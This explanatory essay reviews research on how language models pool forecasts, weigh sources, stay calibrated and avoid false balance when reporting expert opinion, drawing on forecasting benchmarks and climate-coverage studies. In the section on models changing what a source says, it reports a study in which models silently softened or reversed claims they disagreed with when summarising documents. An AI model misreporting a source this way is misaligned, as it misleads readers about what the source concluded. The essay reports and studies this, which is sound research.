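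Extremizing makes sense when experts have different evidence and each has been too cautious because they lack what the others know. It makes less sense the more evidence they share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* finds cases where the pooled forecast should move back towards the starting probability. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because their forecasts have largely converged. Caution is also needed when the experts are overconfident, because extremizing would exaggerate their error.

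Any of these methods can give more weight to experts with better track records. If the expert who said 80% gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the linear average rises from 40% to 50%. If the expert who said 10% gets half the weight instead, the average falls to about 33%. In this example, the weights matter much more than whether the average is linear or geometric. But weights based on a handful of past forecasts may mostly reflect luck. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses past forecasts to learn how much weight each language model should get in a pooled forecast.

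No formula for combining forecasts is right for every group of experts, because the right one depends on how their evidence is related, as Weatherson also argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021). If a language model can't tell how the experts reached their views, it would do better to report their individual forecasts, such as 10%, 30% and 80%, than only a pooled figure.

### Which sources language models follow

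Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much weight language models give to different sources. They used 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and chose between the two answers. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

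All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

This order is a reasonable default for a fact such as someone's date of birth, which a civil registry should know, but it is less suitable for forecasts. Official forecasters have been no better than private ones at predicting recessions, and some of the most misleading headlines of October 2022 came from members of a US House committee. A source's past accuracy on the same kind of question would be a better guide than its type.

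Schuster and colleagues attributed one answer to a government agency and the other to social media users. When they repeated the social media answer in three different ways, models switched from preferring the agency's answer to preferring the social media one.

| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
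| In two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| In one table that named both users | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media answer when it appeared in two tables, even if both tables came from the same user. The models still favored the government agency when a single table named two users.

The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional source. Under Bayes' rule, a second copy from the same user should change nothing, so the strong response to it was a mistake. Something similar happens when many websites reprint one forecast. A second user might add some evidence, but the weak response may have been reasonable because nothing showed whether the two users were independent.

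The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Asking a model which source is more credible is also an unreliable check, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the models named one source as more credible but favoured the other when answering a question.

Most models also gave little probability to leaving the question open. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had named sources. Without sources, nothing in the tables favoured either answer, so this option was correct. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%, but this fell to 46% when the sources were named.

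Finetuning worked better than instructions. The researchers trained a copy of Google's Gemma-3 4B so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the same answers the original model gave when the table appeared once. They also instructed it to consider the sources. When the choice was between a government agency and an unnamed source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. It had trained only on newspapers and individual people, so the remedy also worked on kinds of source it had not seen.

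The remedy may work less well on real news. The repeated tables were identical, whereas journalists usually rewrite a forecast in their own words. A language model would have to detect that ten different articles all rely on the Bloomberg model, without dismissing a second forecaster who reached the same conclusion independently. Schuster and colleagues did not test this or let the models reason before answering, and newer models may do better.

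### When models change what a source says

A model can also give a source too little weight without telling the reader. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally hold to be true in one and contradicted it in the other. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked each model for a one-sentence summary and counted how often it reported the claim accurately.

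In a test of 22 model versions from eight families, every one summarised documents less accurately when it disagreed with them. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and accurately summarised only 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family.

Some summaries weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Others reversed it, presenting the opposite as the document's conclusion without any warning. Reversals became much more common after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. On documents about safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, one version of Tulu-3 70B reversed 6.2% of claims before preference training and 46.9% after it. The share of accurate summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%.

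Reversals were rare in a test with 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The models misreported many of these posts, but mostly by softening them. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the informal posts stated their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did.

Some of what they measured as softening may be good practice. They scored phrases such as "according to the document" as failures if the document had presented the claim as proven. When a forecast is disputed, the attribution shows the reader whose opinion it is. But changing "effectively certain" to "possible" in a summary of Bloomberg's report would hide how confident Bloomberg had been and mislead a reader who later wanted to judge its record.

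The gap was close to zero for documents on contested political, historical and scientific questions, where the models were not already confident of an answer. Disputed forecasts may be similar, although Zahraei and colleagues did not test them. But a model trained on thousands of articles predicting a recession might have become confident that one was coming. It could then soften or reverse the conclusions of a report by an economist who disagreed, hiding the dissent that readers most need to see.

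Telling the models to report only what the document stated, without adding their own knowledge or judgement, raised overall accuracy by a median of 8.8 percentage points across 15 models, but lowered it for five of them. Without that instruction, Gemma-3 12B had often summarised a claim accurately and then added a separate note that it might be wrong, which the researchers counted as accurate. The instruction ruled out such notes, and the model's accuracy on the safety-related documents fell by 26.3 points. The researchers also changed one model's training by rebuilding its preference data to reward accurate summaries of claims it disagreed with, and its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

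## How can calibration be tested before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet. Researchers instead score models on questions that resolve soon, test them on past questions, check whether their forecasts are logically consistent, and compare those forecasts with the range of expert opinion.

### Questions that resolve within months

The most direct method is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and score the answers. ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, works this way. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

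In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In early results on dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

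A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the superforecasters in this comparison answered in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore had to estimate statistically how they would compare with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although such forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting, but the institute also warns that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

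The forecasting site Metaculus has a more recent comparison. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as a group of forecasting bots built on language models. The site hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then scores the ten best bots as a team against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

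| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that summer. Nine of ten had done so in the spring.

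The spring comparison used 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus reported that the bots were behind by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but ahead by 3.47 on numerical ones. These differences come from small samples. The 95% interval for the overall score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, detecting a real gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 800 questions.

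Other recent results also put AI close to the best humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

All this is good evidence about questions that resolve within weeks or months, but much weaker evidence about 2050. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to their views about the end of the century.

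### How much of the score comes from copying?

Many test questions come from sites where people have already published forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may find those forecasts in its training text or through a search. A claim that the model matches human forecasters may then be circular. ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

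In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the market price improves models' scores. ForecastBench gives its baseline models the same questions with and without the price. On an index where always answering "50%" scores 50, their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters "were shown", but the calculation used a later and more accurate price, from the day the forecasts were due. Most leaderboard entries (204 of 273) still did no better than the price the forecasters had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier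 scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's on the questions each had answered.

Repeating a good prediction market price can be useful to a reader, as long as the answer names the market. But it reveals little about the model's own judgement, and many long-range disputes have no active market to copy.

### How past questions leak their answers

Waiting for events can take months, so researchers often back-test, which takes hours. They give a model only the information available at some past date and ask it to predict what happened next. But Paleka and colleagues found that the answers leak to the model in several ways.

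A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose researchers in 2026 collect old questions of the form "Will this happen before 2050?" and keep only those they can already grade. Every answer will be yes, because a "no" can't be final until 2050. One published set included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", and Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a model that knew when they had resolved. This flaw is worst for long-range forecasts, which are the ones that most need a substitute test.

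Search tools also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the results were mainly about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot of 2021. Some pages had the wrong date. Others were old, but the search engine ranked them highly because it had learned from later events.

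A model may also have information about events after its stated training cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, and it answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Telling a model to ignore the outcome does not solve the problem. A review by Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if they did not have the outcome. A model trained in 2026 therefore can't show what it would have said in October 2022 about a recession.

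Even without leaks, a ranking can favour reckless forecasters, because many outcomes depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election in which each of two parties has a 50% chance of winning. A forecaster who answers "50%" every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who treats a party's victory as certain gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1, for an average of 0.5. If ten forecasters do this, each picking a party at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and ranks first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a forecaster who gambles this way is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

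They also suggest trading on prediction markets as a final test and reporting the results in detail. Anecdotes about profits are much weaker evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. For example, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a company founder describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months.

### Checking forecasts against each other

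Consistency checks need no outcomes, so researchers can apply them today to forecasts about 2050. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong. Someone could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, and the guaranteed profit of 20 cents is a natural measure of the inconsistency.

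Conditional forecasts allow a stricter check. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040, and a 40% chance of mass unemployment if it does. The chance of both must be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the model puts that chance at 35%, its forecasts are inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that scores on some checks of conditional forecasts correlated strongly with Brier scores across forecasters. The paper also includes a set of long-range questions.

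That correlation may only mean that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A consistent forecast can still be wrong. Bloomberg's forecasts of a recession within 10, 11 and 12 months were perfectly consistent, because the probability never fell as the period got longer. A gambler who assumes that one party will win can also be consistent about everything that follows.

Conditional questions matter for policy because governments want to know what will happen if they act. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and compare a model's probability with how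 often the event happens. They can also change one decision and measure its effect. They can't do either with real events, but a model that is calibrated about a game may not be calibrated about an economy.

### Comparing a model with experts

Researchers can also compare a model's forecast with the spread of expert opinion. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues surveyed, half of the experts expected generative AI to assist with between 9% and 30% of US work hours in 2030. A forecast of 60% is far outside that range. It may be right, but the model should have a reason for it that most of the experts lacked.

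Forecasts can be compared fairly only if they were made on the same date. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. One company's forecasts date from 16 June and the Metaculus figures from 11 August, so some of the differences between them could reflect eight weeks of news.

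A model can agree with experts and still be inaccurate, because experts can all make the same mistake. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In November, as Euronews reported, Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. A model that had also answered "5%" would have passed any test of agreement with those forecasters.

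### Caution near certainty

Some models make moderate forecasts when they can see a market price, even though they learn from confident text. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* using Prophet Arena, which draws its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model received the same news summaries and market prices. The main results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, of which 76% were about sport and only 7% about politics.

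| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. All five models had lower calibration error than the market, but only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, by a margin too small to be conclusive. GPT-5 would have lost about six cents of every dollar it bet. The models did best against the market when they forecast well in advance. In the last few hours, prices responded to news faster than the models did.

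In a smaller sample of 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 0% or 100%, even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave probabilities closer to the market's.

The models' caution looks like a fault in the researchers' charts because the charts include only outcomes that happened. Any forecaster below the market price will seem too timid in such a sample, even if the market was overconfident. To tell whether the caution was justified, we would also need the cases where the market was nearly certain and wrong. The models' lower calibration error suggests that some of their caution was sensible.

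Good Judgment gives an example in which more cautious forecasts were less accurate. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times was at times below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored best. But one success can't show whether their certainty was justified, just as Bloomberg's one failure couldn't show whether the economists' 63% was well calibrated.

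### Rewarding a model for honest probabilities

Developers can also train models to be calibrated. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns the habits that the scoring method rewards.

Suppose a recession has a 63% chance, and the grading software gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that predicts a recession scores 0.63 points on average, while one that says it doesn't know scores nothing. The model should therefore always guess, and it loses no points by sounding certain. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing scores 0.63 − 3 × 0.37 = −0.48 points on average, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but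 the model still has no reason to give the 63% figure itself.

A proper scoring rule can test calibration before the outcome is known. The table compares four answers when the true chance of the event is 63%. Models minimise logarithmic loss when they learn to predict text, but here the loss applies to the event instead of the next word.

| Stated chance | Average points for right-or-wrong grading | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic loss |
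|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 0.63 | 0.37 | Infinite |

Right-or-wrong grading treats all four answers as the same prediction. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both lowest for the honest answer, but the logarithmic loss penalizes near-certainty much more.

Mistakes in recording outcomes can distort this reward. If 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events with a 99.9% chance will appear to happen only 97.9% of the time, so a model will score best by reporting 97.9%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when a search tool decides the outcomes of machine-written questions. Training on such data could teach a model to avoid extreme probabilities even when they are right.

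Calibration alone would also be a poor reward. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

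In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared two models trained with these rewards with the Qwen3 models they were built from. OpenForecaster-8B, whose training rewarded both accuracy and Brier scores, lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.157 and the calibration error from 0.164 to 0.084. Future-as-a-label-32B, whose reward used the logarithmic loss, lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.137 and the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.046.

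Dai and colleagues instead leave the forecasting model unchanged. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. Two curves can both average 60% while one has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the other 20.

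Training on outcomes alone can't determine how wide the calibrator's curve should be, because each event either happens or doesn't, and both curves predict that equally well. So the researchers also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. They trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

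| Method, starting from Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Human forecasts | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling, a simple formula that stretches or shrinks every probability in the same way, produced most of the improvement. The calibrator's advantage was clearer on new questions from Kalshi, where Platt scaling raised the calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A correction that improves calibration on one set of questions can therefore worsen it on another, which is a reason to be careful about applying one learned from short-range questions to forecasts for 2050.

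Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident in this study but well calibrated in Prophet Arena, where it had access to news and market prices. The questions also differed, so the prices may not fully explain the difference. Still, developers should not assume that a model that is well calibrated when given a market price will stay calibrated without one.

### Should a model match outcomes or experts?

The calibrator learns from both outcomes and human opinion, but the two can conflict. If experts put an event at 60% and its true chance is 30%, a model that copies them adds (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 to its expected Brier score, a mistake that only outcomes can reveal.

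Outcomes arrive slowly and provide limited training data. Each question yields a single yes or no, many questions depend on the same events, and no outcomes from 2050 exist yet. A model trained only on economic questions from 2023 might learn that recessions don't happen. Expert forecasts provide more information per question and already exist for distant dates.

The evidence so far supports a modest role for expert opinion. Adding human forecasts improved the calibrator's Brier score by only 0.003. For Polymarket questions, the spread it learned from was the change in price over time rather than disagreement between forecasters. In a separate experiment, Metaculus adjusted a bot's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's community. With the adjusted instructions, the bot averaged 2.76 points a question in live forecasting, compared with 4.71 with the original ones.

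A model can estimate the probability of an event and also report what experts think, as long as it keeps the two claims separate. Its probability should aim to predict the outcome. Its report should match the experts' actual answers, which developers can check today without waiting until 2030.

### Should a model give its own long-range probability?

Hearing only that experts' estimates vary widely may not help a reader much in deciding whether to retrain for a new career. A single probability is easier to use, and models now forecast near-term events about as well as the best humans. They can also consider more evidence than most experts have time to read. If experts share a bias, as they seem to on AI progress, a model that only reports their views will pass the bias on. A model that gives no probability can still suggest one through its choice of words and examples, so withholding the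 number doesn't keep it neutral.

Nobody has shown that any forecaster, human or AI, is calibrated about events decades away. A model's estimate may also be a blend of the expert forecasts in its training text, weighted by how often each appeared, in which case averaging it with those forecasts would count them twice. Since many people use the same few models, an error in one model's estimate could spread much further than one economist's mistake. AI progress is a poor subject on which to trust a model over the experts because, according to Alexander, the best AI forecasters have underestimated it too.

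The case against a model giving its own estimate is stronger when the model volunteers one than when a user asks for it. By default, a model should report the experts' range, because it can support that with evidence. If a user asks for the model's own estimate, refusing would withhold something useful, but the model should keep its estimate separate from the experts' and explain any large difference.

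Developers can make long-range estimates easier to test by also asking for nearer milestones. A model that predicts AI will assist with half of all work hours by 2040 should also give estimates for 2027 and 2030. If those are badly wrong, users will have a reason to doubt the later one long before 2040.

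## When does giving both sides mislead?

A language model can report an expert view accurately and still mislead readers about how many experts hold it. False balance means presenting positions as evenly matched when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. False consensus is the opposite mistake of presenting a disputed matter as though experts agreed on it. The recession headlines of October 2022 created a false consensus. A developer who tries to prevent false consensus by training a model to add an opposing view to every claim may create false balance instead.

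Writing about climate change often gives both sides of a question that experts have largely settled, or states a disputed forecast as fact. Experts overwhelmingly agree that people are causing the recent warming, but they disagree widely about how much economic damage it will do.

### Climate change in the newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They compared a random sample of 636 of the 3,543 news articles with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

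In the sample, 340 articles dealt with the cause of the warming. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach that Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the scientific position. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% emphasised doubts about it.

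In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution to global warming. From 1990, as the subject became more political, a small group of sceptics became prominent and reporters gave them equal space. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that journalists present both sides when they lack the time or expertise to check claims. A rule that a language model must always present both sides could likewise lead it to do so instead of checking claims.

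Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of 367 articles about how to respond to global warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias because scientists' declarations and international agreements had called for immediate action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) rightly objects that this confuses what the science has found with what governments ought to do. Research can establish that emissions warm the planet, but the right response also depends on costs and on what people today owe to later generations. The 53% is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78%. Even the 53% may include some early articles that were fair at the time, since in 1996 the IPCC described the human influence only as "discernible".

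Newspaper coverage of climate change has since improved. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, analysed 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 sources in five English-speaking countries. McAllister said nine in ten stories had accurately reported the human contribution, according to *Reporting on climate change has become more accurate*. But the older articles are still online, where developers can collect them as training text.

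Pielke Jr., in *Climate Journalism is Broken*, argues that the correction went too far. He says the idea that balance is a form of bias drove dissenting voices out of the established media, so climate reporting now typically includes no disagreement. He cites an unreviewed 2021 paper on a Pacific Northwest heatwave that received eight times as much coverage as the most-covered peer-reviewed paper of 2020. That is evidence that journalists like dramatic results, but it doesn't show that they left out experts who disagreed.

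### How a pair of quotations misleads readers

Counting articles does not show what readers conclude from them. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether two opposing quotations mislead people even when they can see exactly how many experts are on each side.

Koehler used real answers from a panel of economists at leading US universities. He showed each of 402 people one of four statements, with the percentages of the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants also saw a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

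| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Chance that two panellists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

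The last column is the sum of the squared shares in the other three. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.87. Koehler asked participants to estimate this chance, to rate how far the panel agreed, and to predict how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement.

On the first two statements, participants who read the quotations saw much less agreement among the economists than participants who saw only the percentages. The quotations also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on these statements to guide government policy. On the other two statements, where the economists really were divided, the quotations made little difference. The order of the percentages and quotations had no reliable effect on how much agreement participants saw.

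In the carbon tax example, one quotation from each side gives each dissenting economist about 46 times as much space as each economist in the majority. A reader could also easily misunderstand the label "disagreed", because neither the dissenter on taxi fares nor the one on the carbon tax was defending the opposite of the majority view. The first wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The second thought that both policies were ineffective.

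Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. Participants estimated a film's score out of 100 from a count of its positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst ones. In the third experiment, people who read the excerpts gave well-reviewed films an average of 84, compared with 89 for people who saw only the count. Both groups gave mediocre films about 54. The effects were fairly small, and some comparisons were not statistically significant. The effect was largest when Koehler asked participants to rate each excerpt, which made them read it. News readers may pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a percentage, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

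The cause is still uncertain. People may forget that the experimenter chose the dissenter for disagreeing, or may assume that two comments represent two equal camps. Conflict between experts may also make them less sure of everything. If people assume equal camps, quoting experts in proportion to how many hold each view should help, but Koehler did not test this.

### Telling readers where most experts stand

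The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* describes this as presenting the conflicting views and saying where most expert opinion lies. The BBC has adopted this approach.

Koehler reviews earlier experiments on this remedy, several of them about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Statements about the weight of evidence reduced the distortion, but vague ones, such as a note that an expert held a minority view, did not always remove it. Koehler's own results show that exact percentages don't remove it either. In one vaccine experiment, numbers did more to correct people's own beliefs when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

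The evidence that balance distorts perceptions is mixed. In one experiment that Koehler cites, a comment from a disagreeing expert did not reliably affect how certain the science seemed to readers. Northwestern University (2022) later reported a study in which false balance led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

Readers may also learn what experts think without changing their own minds. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* cites experiments in which messages about the scientific consensus did not change people's beliefs about climate change or their support for policies to limit it. Other researchers reply that the paper leaves out contrary findings. But a language model should aim to describe expert opinion accurately, and it can do that without persuading anyone.

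### From the cause of warming to its cost

Koehler cites surveys in which about 97% of research reports, and of climate experts, support the view that people are causing global warming. Quoting one expert on each side of that question would mislead readers. But a forecast of economic damage depends on several further steps that experts agree on less.

*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) describes how economists calculate these forecasts. One set of equations turns emissions into a rise in temperature. A damage function then turns that temperature into economic losses, and a third formula gives the cost of reducing emissions. Economists usually add up the costs and losses over a century or more, giving less weight to those further in the future.

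The temperature step is already uncertain. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report by five scientists with a reputation for disputing mainstream conclusions about climate change. They noted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the surface by 1.8°C in some climate models and 5.7°C in others. That range includes values below 2.0°C, where they said no emission controls would be worth their cost, and values above 4.5°C, where they said immediate and aggressive controls would become more imperative.

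The discount rate economists choose matters even more. This is the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. At 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $370 today, but at 5% it counts as about $8. Two economists who expect the same weather damage in 2126 could therefore differ almost fiftyfold about how much it is worth paying to prevent it.

Smaller technical choices also change the result. Most forecasts assume that every season warms by the same amount. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, allows for differences between seasons. This lowers annual mid-century growth by a further 0.052 percentage points (range 0.015 to 0.088), about 16% of the damage under the usual method. The implied annual loss rises from roughly 0.33 to 0.38 points.

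An answer about climate change can state plainly that humans are causing it and still give a wide range for the economic damage. Adding a sceptic's view on the cause would create false balance. The damage estimate needs a range because readers could take a single figure to mean that experts agree on the amount.

### Do both camps claim too much certainty?

Manski accuses both sides of the American climate debate of incredible certitude. He compares the Department of Energy's report with one that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published two months later. The academies' report concluded that evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become even stronger since 2009. It cited no contrarian research, did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions, and described the damage in words instead of estimating its size.

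Manski gives the contrarian report some credit for putting numbers on uncertainty. But he calls its effort to portray mainstream research as biased "relentless", and he criticises its reasoning about policy. The report argued against regulating US vehicle emissions because one country's rules would barely affect the global climate. Manski points out that this could equally be an argument for countries to act together.

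One of his examples is weak. He cites the American Meteorological Society's claim that people who study the evidence "overwhelmingly agree" as a conventional certitude. That term applies to predictions, but the society was describing how many scientists hold a view, which surveys can check. A better example would have been its claim that climate change is "harmful overall", since that depends partly on how one weighs gains against losses.

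In an earlier draft, *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Manski also accused climate forecasters of wishful extrapolation because some make firm predictions of temperature and sea level from models that may be unrealistic. Manski thought forecasts of tipping points were especially doubtful because they have no historical precedent. The September paper omits this criticism.

Mainstream scientists have engaged with the contrarians more than the academies' report might suggest. Dessler and Kopp (2025) coordinated a reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, which concluded that the Department of Energy's five authors had failed to represent the evidence adequately. It runs to about 450 pages and has more than 85 authors, according to Kaplan (2025), *Climate Experts' Review U.S. DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Manski does not discuss the reply,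 although it weakens his picture of two camps that refuse to engage with each other's arguments.

Curry (2025), one of the five contrarian authors, complained in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* of "whining and posturing" and wrote that scientists had offered very little serious, constructive criticism. Pielke Jr. argues in *Science is Not Team Sport* that the two documents together show how not to assess science, a position close to Manski's.

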